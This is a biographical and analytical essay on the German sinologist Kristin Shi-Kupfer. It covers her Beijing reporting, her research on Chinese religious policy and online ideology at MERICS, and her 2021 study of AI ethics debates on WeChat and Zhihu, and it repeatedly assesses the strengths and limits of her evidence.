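# Kristin Shi-Kupfer: from Beijing correspondent to MERICS and the Trier chair in sinology

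## Studies in Trier and China, the doctorate, and reporting from Beijing

Kristin Shi-Kupfer (born 1974) is a German sinologist and political scientist who works on Chinese politics, media and digital society. She is professor of sinology at Trier University in western Germany and a Senior Associate Fellow of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank founded in 2013. Earlier, she studied religious groups in China and reported from Beijing, publishing that work under the name Kristin Kupfer.

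The main dates, most of them from the University of Trier's profile *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer* and from MERICS's *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, are these:

- 1994 to 2001: studies of sinology and political science at Trier, Fudan University in Shanghai and Henan University in Kaifeng
- 2007 to 2011: journalist in Beijing for German-language media
- 2009 (2010 in one source): doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum
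- from 2011 at the latest: research associate at the University of Freiburg
- 2013 to September 2020: head of a research area at MERICS
- since then: the professorship at Trier

Sinology is the academic study of China through its language and sources. Sinologists learn Chinese to read what people in China write, from classical texts to party documents and online forum posts. Political science added questions about power, which in China lead quickly to the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, taken as one system). The Party claims authority over churches, newspapers and websites as well as ministries, so studying any of them soon involves studying the Party.

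### Shanghai, Kaifeng and a night in Hong Kong

Shi-Kupfer first went to China in 1996, to Fudan University in Shanghai. In *I Was in Hong Kong During the Night of the Handover*, a 2019 interview with Désirée Meili for Asia Society Switzerland, she described a city that already had skyscrapers everywhere. She said the former concessions, districts that foreign powers had once run, still gave a sense of China's uneasy history with the West. She remembered people being curious and wanting to practise their English.

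For her second year she chose to move to Kaifeng, a much smaller city on the Yellow River in Henan province. She told Meili that Shanghai was the "modern, liberal, and international part of China" and that she also wanted to learn about the core of Chinese traditions. Kaifeng had almost no foreigners, and people often wanted to touch her blond hair. After the two years, she thought China was comparable to Europe in the variety of its local cultures and roughly in size.

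In 1997 she also went to Hong Kong with a few friends to see Britain hand the city back to China, and they stood in the crowd that night in heavy rain. On Hong Kong Island, the more international part of the city, people were celebrating. People in Mongkok, elsewhere in Kowloon and on the smaller islands were more hesitant, and she connected this with their being unable to afford to emigrate to Canada or the United States, as many others had done. Nobody knew whether Beijing would keep its promise of "one country, two systems" or send in the army.

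This memory is 22 years old, but it includes a detail that an eyewitness can supply, the difference in mood between one district and the next. Elsewhere in the interview, when discussing later protests in Hong Kong (half a million people in 2003 against a national security law, the Occupy Central movement of 2014, and the demonstrations of 2019), she cited regular university polls that recorded a shift in how residents saw their identity. She cited nothing comparable for mainland opinion. She said mainlanders had at first admired Hong Kong and travelled there for milk powder they could trust, but later came to find its people ungrateful. She thought many now shared the Party's view of the protesters as troublemakers. That may well be right, but it is an experienced observer's impression, and she introduced it with "I think".

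### The doctorate and the religious groups

Her doctoral thesis at Bochum was titled "Emergence and Development of Spiritual-Religious Groups in China after 1978". Deng Xiaoping began the policy of reform and opening in 1978. The term "spiritual-religious groups" covers more than churches, and a good deal of China's religious life in those decades took place outside them. Falun Gong, a movement built around qigong breathing and meditation exercises, claimed tens of millions of practitioners before the government set out to eliminate it in 1999, according to Brookings (2016).

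The University of Trier page and Religion Watch, a publication that follows religious trends, date Shi-Kupfer's doctorate to 2009, but the 2015 speaker profile *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, from the Berlin digital society conference re:publica, dates it to 2010. Both could be correct, since German universities often examine a thesis in one year and confer the title only after its publication, though this is a guess. The year on her own university's page is the safer one, and in either case she finished the doctorate while working as a journalist in Beijing.

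German China scholars had paid little attention to religion in the People's Republic. Gänßbauer (2000), in a text based on a talk to the German Association for Chinese Studies, quoted a 1993 complaint that new books on the country neglected religion or left it out altogether. One exception was Karin Fiedler's dissertation on the business ethics of Protestants in Shanghai, submitted in Trier in 1999. Shi-Kupfer was a student there at the time, but there is no evidence that Fiedler's work influenced her choice of subject.

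Five years before her doctorate, she published an article on part of its subject in the journal *Social Compass*. *Christian-inspired groups in the People's Republic of China after 1978* (Kupfer, 2004) covers new groups with Christian roots and how state and party authorities reacted to them. Routledge later included the article in a collection on religion in contemporary China, under the name Shi-Kupfer (2018).

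The party-state's treatment of such groups is easiest to follow through its own rules. Philipp Hetmanczyk's *Ideologiewandel in der chinesischen Religionspolitik* begins its account of the reform era with Document 19 of 1982. During the Cultural Revolution the authorities had banned all religious activity. In Document 19 the Party accepted that religion would long outlast the old class system and that repression alone would not remove it. The state was neither to promote nor to forbid religion, provided that it was "normal" (*zhengchang*). The opposite of normal was *xiejiao*, usually translated as "cult" or "heretical teaching". But the document did not define normal religion, so local officials had wide discretion and often reached contradictory decisions.

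Religious communities used the gaps to reorganise. By the early 1990s the government's Bureau of Religious Affairs was reporting that 70 percent of religious activity was outside its control. Two new regulations followed in 1994. One covered the religious activities of foreigners, and the other required religious sites to register, with annual inspections and the threat of closure. Under further rules, in force from March 2005, whether a group was acceptable depended less on its beliefs than on its willingness to join the state's system of supervision. Hetmanczyk reads these rules as meaning that, in practice, a group became heterodox simply by staying unregistered.

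Shi-Kupfer came to a similar view. In a late 2011 interview with the magazine of the Swiss Bible Society, summarised by Religion Watch, she argued that the government worries more about the political and organisational power of religion than about its teachings. Consumerism does not trouble it, because people who are busy getting richer have no time for politics. Official churches, with their older congregations, cause little alarm. The unregistered "house churches" have younger members and a wider range of activities, and officials become concerned when one takes up political topics, attracts intellectuals or grows large and well organised.

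She had seen crosses on the walls of some hospitals and a small chapel in a nursing home. Whether such things were possible depended on local circumstances and officials. She also acknowledged that a few extreme groups among the house churches had committed kidnappings and murders. In her account, the government used those isolated cases to brand other house churches as cults and ban them when it felt they were growing too fast.

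The details about the crosses and the chapel come from direct observation. The claim about what the government fears is an inference, since officials seldom explain a ban by saying that a congregation has become too well organised. Hetmanczyk, who worked from regulations and speeches, also found that supervision mattered more than doctrine, which supports the inference. Neither kind of evidence could show how often officials across the country applied the rule this way.

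### Beijing, 2007 to 2011

Shortly before moving to Beijing, she wrote *Yin Yang gesucht* ("Yin and Yang Wanted"), an overview of China's social conflicts for the German weekly *Jungle World* (Kupfer, 2007). The article is desk research by someone who knew the literature, with no interviews or scenes. She put average rural income at just under 300 euros a year, about a third of what city dwellers earned, and the richest tenth's share of national income at around 45 percent. Local protests were escalating faster and often ended in violence. She still judged the system stable, because the discontented had no organised alliances and the Party could suppress any attempt to form them. She later applied this argument about organisation to churches.

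She began working in Beijing as a freelance journalist in May 2007. According to re:publica, she was a correspondent for the Austrian news magazine *Profil*, the German Protestant news agency epd and the regional newspaper *Südwest Presse*, and also wrote for ZEIT Online, the daily *taz* and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Beijing hosted the Olympics in August 2008, early in this period. That year she contributed an article on China's Olympic challenge, "Reibungslos und grün" ("Smooth and Green"), to Sausmikat and Fritsche's brochure *Schneller, höher, weiter*. On 1 October she published a longer assessment with Shi Ming, a freelance journalist who worked for the German broadcasters ARD and ZDF.

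That assessment comes from *Gebrochenes Gold* ("Broken Gold") by Kupfer and Shi (2008), which appeared in a background series for an EU-funded civil society project and is more essay than news report. Kupfer and Shi granted that the government had achieved the safe, well-run Games it wanted. They also reported that the authorities had set aside three parks for demonstrations but approved none of the applications. Two elderly women who applied to protest against the demolition of their homes were sentenced to a year of re-education through labour, though the sentence did not stand. Soon after the closing ceremony, hundreds of residents of Chaoyang, a Beijing district that had hosted Olympic events, protested in the streets against the reopening of a waste incinerator.

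The best passage is about Liu Xiang, the hurdler and former Olympic champion whom officials had built up as a national symbol. When he withdrew injured, Kupfer and Shi described grief, anger and worry about Liu himself, along with criticism of the sports system that had put such pressure on him. Many Western observers might have expected wounded national pride instead. Kupfer and Shi found that the same people could be proud of the Games and scathing about their cost. They wrote that, as far as they could observe on the streets of Beijing, the outburst of narrow nationalism that Western commentators had long feared did not come.

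They also read online forums. Small investors kept arguing about falling share prices throughout the Games, even on the discussion board of the *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper. The authors noticed that middle-class Chinese often made the same criticisms of their country as Western journalists when among friends or in Chinese forums, yet some felt personally insulted when a Westerner made them.

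Reporting of this sort is good at showing that something exists. If hundreds of people march against an incinerator a few days after the Olympics, the Games did not silence everybody. It can also show one person holding two opinions that a questionnaire would probably put in separate categories. It is much worse at showing how common anything is. Chaoyang is one district of one city, in a country that had about 1.3 billion people. The people on the streets around the stadiums in August 2008 were also unrepresentative even of Beijing, since the police had intimidated potential troublemakers in advance.

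Access was also a difficulty. Human Rights Watch's 2008 guide for journalists covering the Games, *Die Berichterstattung über die Olympischen Spiele in Peking*, has separate headings for a reporter's rights "in practice" and "in theory". Correspondents hear most from people willing to risk talking, who may not be typical.

Online forums showed Kupfer and Shi opinion from beyond Beijing, but the two openly acknowledged that the forums were biased too. They put the number of internet users at 180 million, perhaps one person in seven. They reasoned that joining long online arguments took both money and time. The very rich had no time and the poor had no money, so the forums mostly showed the mood of the middle class and left out the worries of the rural population.

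### The internet before and after 2009

In her 2019 conversation with Meili, Shi-Kupfer described how the internet had first changed Chinese society. People used their phones to photograph or record problems such as pollution, labour disputes or unfair treatment, and posted the results online. A grievance that would once have stayed in one town could become known across several regions without help from the official media. Many hoped that this pressure from below would force the authorities to change.

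She said the government paid little attention to social media at first. It banned Twitter and Facebook only after the 2009 unrest in Urumqi, the capital of the north-western region of Xinjiang. She thought this was when officials understood the dynamics social media could create and discovered how useful it was for spreading their own story. Social media then became more commercial, and the chat app WeChat and the microblogging platform Weibo built their businesses on shopping, taxis and food delivery as well as information. Meanwhile, the state adopted facial recognition, and in Xinjiang it used tracking technology and apps to get into people's phones, which she called the worst example of what such technology can do.

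Kupfer's own earlier writing is the best evidence that 2009 was not such a clear turning point. In 2007 she noted that the Party wanted to promote the internet while sealing it off from critical content and awkward bloggers. A year later, Kupfer and Shi described filter words, internet police and hired forum writers. They also recounted how Hu Jintao, then head of state and Party, had joined a live online chat for a few minutes, with questions chosen beforehand, and they expected Beijing to use the internet increasingly to gauge public mood. Officials were therefore both policing online debate and using it well before the unrest in Urumqi. The change in 2009 seems to have been narrower, in that officials decided large foreign platforms outside their reach were too dangerous to leave open.

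Observers at the time disagreed about where this was heading. For the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, in June 2009, Deutsche Welle's *Chinese Wall Against Human Rights* announced a panel, with Shi Ming among the speakers, on whether the new platforms favoured the democratic movement or total surveillance. Shi-Kupfer's account ten years later includes both possibilities, beginning with the hopeful one.

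### Freiburg and the turn to digital society

After Beijing she became a research associate at the University of Freiburg's Institute for Sinology. The profiles give no exact dates for the post, but she was already affiliated with Freiburg when she spoke to the Swiss Bible Society's magazine in the last quarter of 2011. Religion was still her subject in that interview. By 2015 she was at MERICS, and her re:publica profile listed her fields as digital society, religious policy, and social change with its conflicts and protests.

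Shi-Kupfer told Meili why she chose Kaifeng, but not why she chose to study the internet. She may have gone home to study how citizens organise online because she had watched them do it as a reporter. The order of her jobs is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

Her writing offers somewhat better clues. The lawyers and journalists in the 2007 article went online to win support for cheated farmers and workers. The Christian lawyers, journalists and teachers she described in 2011 published online because periodicals were harder to get into. In both cases the internet connected people whom the party-state would have preferred to keep apart. The party-state worried about the churches for the same reason. In the Olympic essay, Kupfer and Shi explicitly asked their own field, Western China studies, to work harder at interpreting how city dwellers in China now communicated and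 what that might mean for politics. They wrote that the signals were still too unclear for simple conclusions.

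## Surveys and policy reports at MERICS, 2013 to 2020

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, set up MERICS in 2013 and has been its main funder. MERICS researchers study contemporary China and write for politicians, officials, companies and journalists. Shi-Kupfer joined in the institute's first year as head of the research area on politics, society and media, later called public policy and society. She worked on digital politics, ideology, media policy, civil society and human rights.

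In Beijing she read online forums alongside her reporting, but could only describe what she and Shi Ming noticed there. At MERICS she had colleagues, access to survey funding and software that collected posts by keyword, so she could start counting posts as well. In 2016 she, Hauke Gierow and Karsten Luc published a short paper on the Chinese leadership's struggle for credibility on social media. A much larger study followed a year later.

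### Eleven camps

Xi Jinping, Party leader since 2012, wanted the country to unite behind a single ideology, the "China Path", which the Party presents as an alternative to Western politics and economics. In *Ideas and Ideologies Competing for China's Political Future*, Shi-Kupfer, Ohlberg and colleagues (2017) examined how far people online accepted this ideology. They read Party documents and speeches to establish the official position, and used a survey, interviews and content analysis (sorting texts into categories by fixed rules to count and compare themes) to find out what other people thought.

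The researchers started from the labels that Chinese internet users often give each other, such as "Mao fans", "US fans" or "angry youth". Where it is risky to set out a political programme, a label can stand in for one. They collected such labels, tested them on 100 people from their own networks and put six of them into a survey. Daniela Stockmann, a political scientist at Leiden University and the Hertie School, helped to draft the survey and organised it with money from the European Research Council. In the summer of 2016 a Chinese polling company recruited about 1,550 urban internet users from every part of China except Xinjiang and Tibet.

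The researchers then showed a draft map of opinion to a panel of 16 people. Most were prominent voices the respondents had named, or people those voices recommended. The panel suggested more labels, and the final map had eleven "ideological clusters". Each cluster consists of people who think alike but have mostly never met, and is not an organisation.

| Cluster | What its followers want | Where the label came from |
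|---|---|---|
| Party Warriors | To defend the Party on every issue, some of them for pay | Survey |
| Flag Wavers | Retaliation against anyone who harms Chinese interests | Survey |
| Mao Lovers | A state-run economy and a strong leader | Survey |
| Equality Advocates | A welfare state and limits on capital | Survey |
| US Lovers | A political system like the American one | Survey (two labels) |
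| China Advocates | A Chinese model, with the Party as guarantor of stability | Interviews |
| Industrialists | Technological strength, under whichever system delivers it | Interviews |
| Traditionalists | Confucian hierarchy and family values | Interviews |
| Market Lovers | Less state in the economy | Interviews |
| Democratizers | A free press, independent courts and competitive elections | Interviews |
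| Humanists | Universal values and human rights | Interviews |

Two of the six survey labels were names for US Lovers, one neutral and one hostile, so the survey covered only five of the eleven clusters. The other six came from the panel. Interviews with intellectuals also determined each cluster's position on the map and, partly, how large it looks. Leading members of a cluster, such as the Industrialists, may not be the best judges of its size.

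### What the respondents said

Shi-Kupfer and colleagues reported that 62 percent of respondents wanted China to be more assertive internationally, while about 75 percent approved of the spread of Western values. They concluded that Chinese nationalism is not anti-Western in itself. This conclusion is plausible, but the 62 percent figure came from a question printed as whether China's national influence was too small. Someone could agree that it was and still not want an assertive foreign policy.

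Other answers were also mixed. Fifty-four percent thought there was too little personal freedom in China, but most respondents also put national interests above individual ones. A clear majority thought the market had too much influence. Respondents described US Lovers as "traitors" and "spies" when the survey used the hostile label "Paving the Way Party", but they were noticeably milder about "US fans".

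Because it is difficult to ask direct political questions in an authoritarian state, the researchers asked people to name society's mainstream values instead of their own. "Democracy" and "freedom" were among the most frequent answers. But both words are on the Party's list of "core socialist values", which appears on posters all over China, and some respondents may have just repeated it. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell what people meant by "freedom", which might be human rights or only the freedom to buy things.

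They also cited the Asian Barometer, an independent series of opinion surveys across the region. In 2002, 72 percent of its Chinese participants said democracy was always preferable to any other kind of government. The figure fell to 52 percent in 2011 and to 41.5 percent in the 2014 to 2016 round. Fear may explain some of the drop, but Shi-Kupfer and colleagues thought that at least part of the scepticism was genuine. Given these results, many of the 75 percent who liked "Western values" may have had a way of life in mind rather than Western political systems.

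The 2017 percentages describe city dwellers who were online and willing to fill in a political questionnaire. The polling company matched its panel to China's internet population by age, gender, region, education and social background, but it recruited in cities, and nearly half of all Chinese were still offline in 2016. Kupfer and Shi had described much the same gap in 2008, when they warned that the forums left out rural worries.

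### Four arguments online

For the content analysis, the researchers collected posts from Weibo and five other sites, which ranged from the liberal forum Maoyan to the militaristic Tiexue. They picked four controversies:

- January 2015: the education minister, Yuan Guiren, called for a ban on "Western values" in teaching.
- February 2016: Xi said that Party media must bear the surname "Party", and the property tycoon Ren Zhiqiang objected on Weibo.
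- May 2016: an unnamed "authoritative person" criticised the government's economic policy in the *People's Daily*.
- July 2016: protesters called for a boycott of the American chain KFC after a tribunal in The Hague rejected Chinese claims in the South China Sea.

They took the 20 most influential posts on each controversy from Weibo and three of the forums, 320 in all. They coded every post for its author, ideological leaning and attitude to the Party, China and the West. They also added relevant posts from two smaller sites.

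In the KFC case, most writers of the trending posts opposed the boycott, including many nationalists, who thought the protesters were making China look backward. "We need to boycott these idiots so the nation can rise again," one blogger wrote. Official voices disagreed too. The Communist Youth League claimed that US-loving intellectuals had posed as boycotters to discredit honest patriots. Days later, the *People's Daily* and the news agency Xinhua were trying to calm everyone down.

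Official accounts and Party Warriors together wrote a little over a third of the posts across the four debates, and 56 percent in the debate about the media. In the economic debate, Party Warriors wrote only 4 percent, compared with 28 percent for Market Lovers. Critics generally criticised the Party rather than the nation. Among the Humanists' posts, 41 percent criticised the Party line and 14 percent expressed a negative view of China. These percentages are based on small numbers, because the few posts were divided among many clusters.

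All of these posts had also survived censorship. Fu King-wa of the University of Hong Kong runs Weiboscope, a project that saves deleted Weibo posts, and gave the researchers his data on the education debate. Several popular deleted posts had used Deng Xiaoping's opening policy to attack the minister's position, an argument that none of the surviving posts made.

The main finding holds up fairly well despite this bias. Censors remove critics and paid commentators add loyalists, so the real range of opinion was probably wider than the range visible online. The study is good evidence of online pluralism, the presence of competing political and social views despite censorship, but poor evidence of how many people hold each view. Shi-Kupfer and colleagues called their map an approximation and said that tighter controls had already made a similar study impossible.

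### A narrower range by 2017

They were a little too pessimistic about that, since the institute was able to repeat at least the social media half. MERICS's *The Party does not yet rule over everything* covers two debates from the summer of 2017, about North Korea's missile tests and about the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. It used a similar method, taking the 20 posts with the greatest reach from each of five platforms.

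Party voices now accounted for 58 percent of the posts on North Korea and 60 percent of those on the Belt and Road, up from 20 percent in the KFC debate. On Weibo, the share of liberal voices fell from around 30 percent in 2016 to zero. Disagreement continued on other platforms. One user on Tiexue suggested that a war in Korea would be a good moment to take Taiwan, and a user on Maoyan argued that the Belt and Road was really a way to deal with overproduction at home.

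In the new sample of deleted posts, censors were more likely to remove information than expressions of anger. They deleted a warning about possible radiation from a North Korean nuclear test, and even a polite request for directions around the road closures for the Belt and Road summit in Beijing. MERICS suggested that the authorities feared anything that might bring people together in a particular place or cast doubt on the state's ability to keep them safe.

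The government had tightened the rules in 2017, when it required forums to link accounts to real identities and review posts before publication, and made the administrators of private chat groups liable for what members wrote. But it is hard to tell from the comparison how much had changed, because the Party had far more at stake in the Belt and Road, Xi's own showpiece, than in a fast-food boycott. The "zero" on Weibo is also based on about 40 posts.

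The grouping is also odd. MERICS merged the old clusters into party-state, liberal and nationalistic voices, and counted Equality Advocates as liberals even though that cluster had wanted more state control of the media in 2016. Market Lovers do not appear in any of the three groups. The drop is believable, but its size is much less certain.

### Other maps of Chinese opinion

The map has two axes, one from nationalistic to universal and the other from paternalistic to laissez-faire. Shi-Kupfer and her colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu and by Sebastian Veg, so any resemblance to those earlier maps is weak evidence that there really are eleven clusters.

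Pan and Xu's results in *China's Ideological Spectrum* are a better test. In a large online survey, they found that people who preferred authoritarian rule also tended to favour nationalism, state intervention in the economy and traditional values. Supporters of democratic institutions tended to favour markets and to be less nationalistic. This fits the wide gap that the MERICS researchers saw between universalists and nationalists. But Pan and Xu also found that people's views on different issues were only loosely linked, so dividing the general public into eleven separate camps looks too neat.

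Andreas Møller Mulvad's later model of Chinese opinion also has two dimensions, but it covers elite intellectuals, who probably hold more consistent positions than ordinary people. The broad divide is therefore better supported than the distinctions between groups such as Humanists and Democratizers.

### China's Digital Rise

By 2019 Shi-Kupfer was also writing about the companies and ministries behind the technology. In autumn 2018 the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, commissioned a paper on China's digital future. *China's Digital Rise* (Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg, 2019), a report dated April 2019, expands that paper. It draws on government plans, laws, company announcements, press articles and consultants' figures, and includes case studies of 5G mobile networks, AI, blockchain and quantum computing.

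According to the MERICS announcement (2019), she argued that China's digital ambitions are "mainly state-driven" and depend on close cooperation between the Party, the state and private companies. Most of the evidence describes how this works. The state kept foreign competitors out while Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grew. It steers money into favoured technologies through guidance funds, sets up Party committees inside companies and sometimes buys 1 or 2 percent of a listed firm as "special management shares". Regulators often let companies experiment and wrote the rules afterwards.

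The same report gives many examples of the state not getting its way, which justifies the word "mainly". Government plans therefore have to be checked against what companies do. Private companies and government offices were both reluctant to hand over data for the Social Credit System, a set of schemes for rating and sanctioning people and firms. Officials worried that Alibaba had built its own administrative structures, with separate customs arrangements and even security guards. Private investors practically ran the Bitcoin business until Beijing clamped down in 2017.

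In their discussion of 5G, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg reported that China had 14.1 network sites per 10,000 people, more than Germany (8.7) or the United States (4.7) but fewer than Japan (17.4). Chinese experts had submitted 40 percent of the standards in the international body that works on 5G, and the Chinese government planned to invest 411 billion dollars in the new networks between 2020 and 2030. They thought the greatest risk to China's lead was political, since the United States, Australia and New Zealand had already shut out the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE.

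The evidence on AI was weaker. After a program from Google's DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Beijing published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. China filed 30,000 AI patents in 2018, two and a half times as many as the United States. The city of Tianjin alone announced a fund of 13.5 billion euros, while France's national fund was 1.5 billion. But announced money may never be spent, and patent counts are a poor measure of quality. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg themselves warned about the limits of such numbers, and pointed out that China had fewer than half as many AI researchers as the United States, depended on foreign chips and risked an "AI bubble".

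That was the position in 2019. By December 2026 the best AI models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest American systems. Chips were still a constraint, because American export controls restricted China's access to the most advanced ones.

### Red lines, contact and the case for leaving

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg described four futures for Europe, depending on whether China was cooperative or assertive and whether Europe was united or divided. In the best one, a united Europe deals with a cooperative China on balanced terms. In the worst, China and the United States leave a fragmented Europe behind.

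Most of their advice was about how Europe could act together. They wanted member states to assess the risks of 5G suppliers jointly and to use access to the European market as leverage for better access to China's. They also wanted Europe to close the export loopholes that let its companies help build Chinese surveillance. They thought joint research should continue, but with "red lines", exit options, equal access to data and an equal right to publish. They also recommended following Chinese experts' online debates, the kind of reading she had been doing since her time in Beijing, for signs of weakness and disagreement.

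In 2019 she took a similar view of her own profession: European think tanks should set red lines and keep up contact with China.

There is a serious case for disengagement instead, and much of the evidence for it is in her own report. China has formally linked civilian and military innovation since 2014, so the results of a joint project can reach the army. Its quantum breakthroughs had depended on working closely with foreign researchers, mostly in Europe. Chinese law can oblige companies to help the intelligence services, and no independent court could enforce a data agreement against the Party's interests. Britain inspected Huawei's equipment for years without coming to trust it enough, and in December 2018 the operator BT decided to exclude the company from its 5G network. A red line is only useful if somebody notices when the other side crosses it and is willing to walk away, and European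 institutions with money and careers invested in a partnership may not be willing to do so.

The case for leaving seems stronger than the case for staying when the technology has military uses, but it is much weaker for research on Chinese society. The 2017 study needed a Chinese polling company, interviews with Chinese opinion leaders and data from Hong Kong, and reading from Berlin could not have replaced them. The choice was also never Europe's alone, as Beijing showed when it sanctioned MERICS in 2021.

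Shi-Kupfer also applied her policy of conditional contact in her advisory work. She sat on the expert committee of the German-Chinese innovation platform, under the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. For the platform's policy briefs, she and George Chen compared data protection in the European Union, the United States and China. The EU had the most complete safeguards. She also belonged to a government advisory group on digital business models, a subject related to her 2020 report on China's platform economy (the marketplaces and apps that connect buyers with sellers).

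She held a fellowship in Paris in 2020 and left her post at MERICS that September for the chair at Trier. In her next large study, published in 2021, she returned to Chinese social media to examine what people there were saying about the ethics of AI.

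## The 2021 study of AI ethics debates on Chinese social media

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, examined what people wrote about AI and ethics on two Chinese platforms between 2014 and 2020. Yishu Mao was a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin. The paper appeared online in *AI & Society* in November 2021, when Shi-Kupfer was already at Trier, and in print in 2023. The two thanked people at a 2019 conference for feedback, so they probably began the work while Shi-Kupfer was still at MERICS.

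Beijing's 2017 AI plan had also called for an ethical framework and laws for the technology by 2030. State-backed institutes, universities and companies then published lists of principles. Mao and Shi-Kupfer wanted to know how people discussed the ethics of AI outside these official documents, who shaped the discussion, where different groups agreed or disagreed, and what this meant for international talks on governing the technology.

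They argued that online criticism can have effects despite censorship. In 2018, for example, Weibo users attacked the AI company Megvii over a demo video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in school. The Ministry of Education then issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools.

### WeChat articles and Zhihu answers

WeChat had over 1.2 billion monthly users in China in 2020. Mao and Shi-Kupfer used only its public accounts, which people and organisations use to publish articles to subscribers. There were about 8.5 million of these accounts, and some of their articles were as long as an academic paper. Zhihu, a question-and-answer forum similar to Quora, had 220 million registered users in 2019. Many of its users worked in the technology industry or studied computer science.

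Mao and Shi-Kupfer expected to find "cultural elites" promoting ideas on WeChat and people close to the technology on Zhihu, which made the two platforms useful to compare. But they left out Weibo, where the Megvii row had taken place and which had provided much of the evidence of online pluralism in the 2017 MERICS study.

WeChat's data interface is hard to access, so the researchers searched its public accounts through Sogou, a Chinese search engine. For the forum Zhihu, they first used Baidu, another search engine, and found 760 threads. They added 363 more once Sogou covered Zhihu too. They searched separately for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", up to 31 December 2020. The earliest results on both platforms dated from November 2014.

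The WeChat search produced 1,173 posts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer kept 395 after removing duplicates, advertisements for books and events, posts without text, and purely factual news reports. On Zhihu, they took each question with three answers. They discarded threads with too few answers, one-sentence questions, and answers that were very short or off topic. This left 124 of 1,123 threads, with 372 answers.

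### Coding a post

They then did a content analysis by hand, with categories they had drawn from the international literature on AI ethics. One Zhihu user wrote in 2020 that AI was good for humanity as a whole but not for every individual. Automation would concentrate wealth in fewer hands, and people who lost their jobs to robots might not see their real income rise. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite this as an example of a neutral view. They do not print its other codes, but their rules would give roughly this:

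| What they recorded | Code for this answer |
|---|---|
| Type of author | General public, unless the user stated a profession |
| Foreign sources | None |
| Context | Labour |
| Overall assessment | Neutral |
| Reasons (up to three) | Social benefits, employment, inequality |
| Recommendations (up to three) | None |

"Neutral" is slightly misleading. It means a writer mentioned both risks and benefits, so the group could include someone quite worried about inequality.

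### Who wrote, and how worried they were

Researchers wrote 47.1 percent of the WeChat articles, media outlets 18.2 percent and the technology industry 18 percent. Only 6.3 percent came from the general public, and 6.1 percent from government-affiliated organisations and party-state media. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3 percent of the posts, people with an industry background 16.1 percent and academics 14 percent.

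The study counted Zhihu users who gave no profession as general public, but many programmers use the forum, so the real share of laypeople was probably lower. On WeChat, it counted scholars at state institutes as academics. One of the most prolific was Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a government body. The party-state therefore had closer ties to the discussion than the 6.1 percent figure suggests.

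The most prolific account belonged to Tencent Research Institute, an arm of the company that owns WeChat. Richter (2026) argues in *Negotiating the future of AI* that platform companies take part in the public debate about AI while also running the places where it happens. The thesis draws on interviews with over 40 people in Germany, the United States and China. Its case study is Meta, but the description fits Tencent well.

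Mao and Shi-Kupfer's overall assessments came out as follows:

| Assessment of AI | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Both risks and benefits ("neutral") | 37.7% | 35.5% |
| Mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Mainly benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% |

Among posts that gave an assessment, nearly the same share saw mainly risks on WeChat (38 percent) as on Zhihu (41 percent). Zhihu users look much more worried when all posts are counted, because over a quarter of the WeChat articles gave no assessment, often because they were academic papers that went straight to philosophical questions. The platforms differed more in optimism, at 10 percent on WeChat and 21 percent on Zhihu.

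### Liability, jobs and the future of humanity

The two groups worried about different things. On WeChat the most common concern was responsibility (18.1 percent of concerns), including who is liable when an AI system fails and whether a machine can have legal or moral standing. Privacy followed with 16.5 percent and bias with 16.1 percent. On Zhihu each of these was below 5 percent. Users there wrote more about employment (11.7 percent), and about inequality and human autonomy (9.4 percent each).

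Some of the Zhihu arguments were Marxist. One user reasoned that capitalists would stop AI from becoming too capable, because workers without wages cannot buy anything. The user thought that without capitalists, everyone could own the machines and wage labour would end. WeChat authors also wrote about inequality. The sociologist Du Junfei described a family who had to carry a 94-year-old woman to the bank and hold her up for its facial recognition system.

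Mao and Shi-Kupfer's category "concerns for humanity" covers fears that AI would surpass and threaten humans, as well as worries about isolation and the loss of human warmth in care and teaching. The science-fiction fears of AI surpassing humans were especially common on Zhihu before 2018. Not all users were frightened, and one wrote in 2014 that the human body was too fragile for the very long run and that civilisation would have to move from carbon to silicon.

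The figure printed for this category on Zhihu, 9.1 percent, is probably a misprint for a much larger one. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call employment, at 11.7 percent, the second most common concern there, and say that Zhihu users particularly emphasised the future of humanity. Both statements make sense only if the true figure is above 11.7 percent. The shares they give for Zhihu also add up to just 54 percent, compared with 91 percent for WeChat.

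WeChat authors often cited foreign sources. About 30 percent cited American ones, 8 percent European ones and 29 percent both. The most cited set of principles was the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics", but authors also discussed the European Commission's ethics guidelines at length, including how Chinese schools and hospitals might apply them. Zhihu users rarely cited anything, and when they did, it was often *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*.

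### What the writers wanted done

On WeChat, 63.5 percent of the articles made recommendations. The most common (31.2 percent of recommendations) was that the state should pass laws and set standards. Another 16.4 percent were to divide responsibility among scientists, companies, officials, the media and the public. Self-regulation by companies made up 9.9 percent, mostly from the companies themselves.

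Only 14.2 percent of the 372 Zhihu posts, or about 53, recommended anything. The most common recommendation, made in 28.3 percent of those (about 15 posts), was that people should adapt. One user advised everyone to learn some programming and quoted Sun Tzu's *Art of War* on knowing yourself and your enemy. Another wrote that change is eternal, which Mao and Shi-Kupfer connected with Daoism. They took both posts as signs that attitudes to AI depend partly on culture. They may be right, but 15 posts is a small number, and advice to learn new skills in response to automation is also fairly common outside China.

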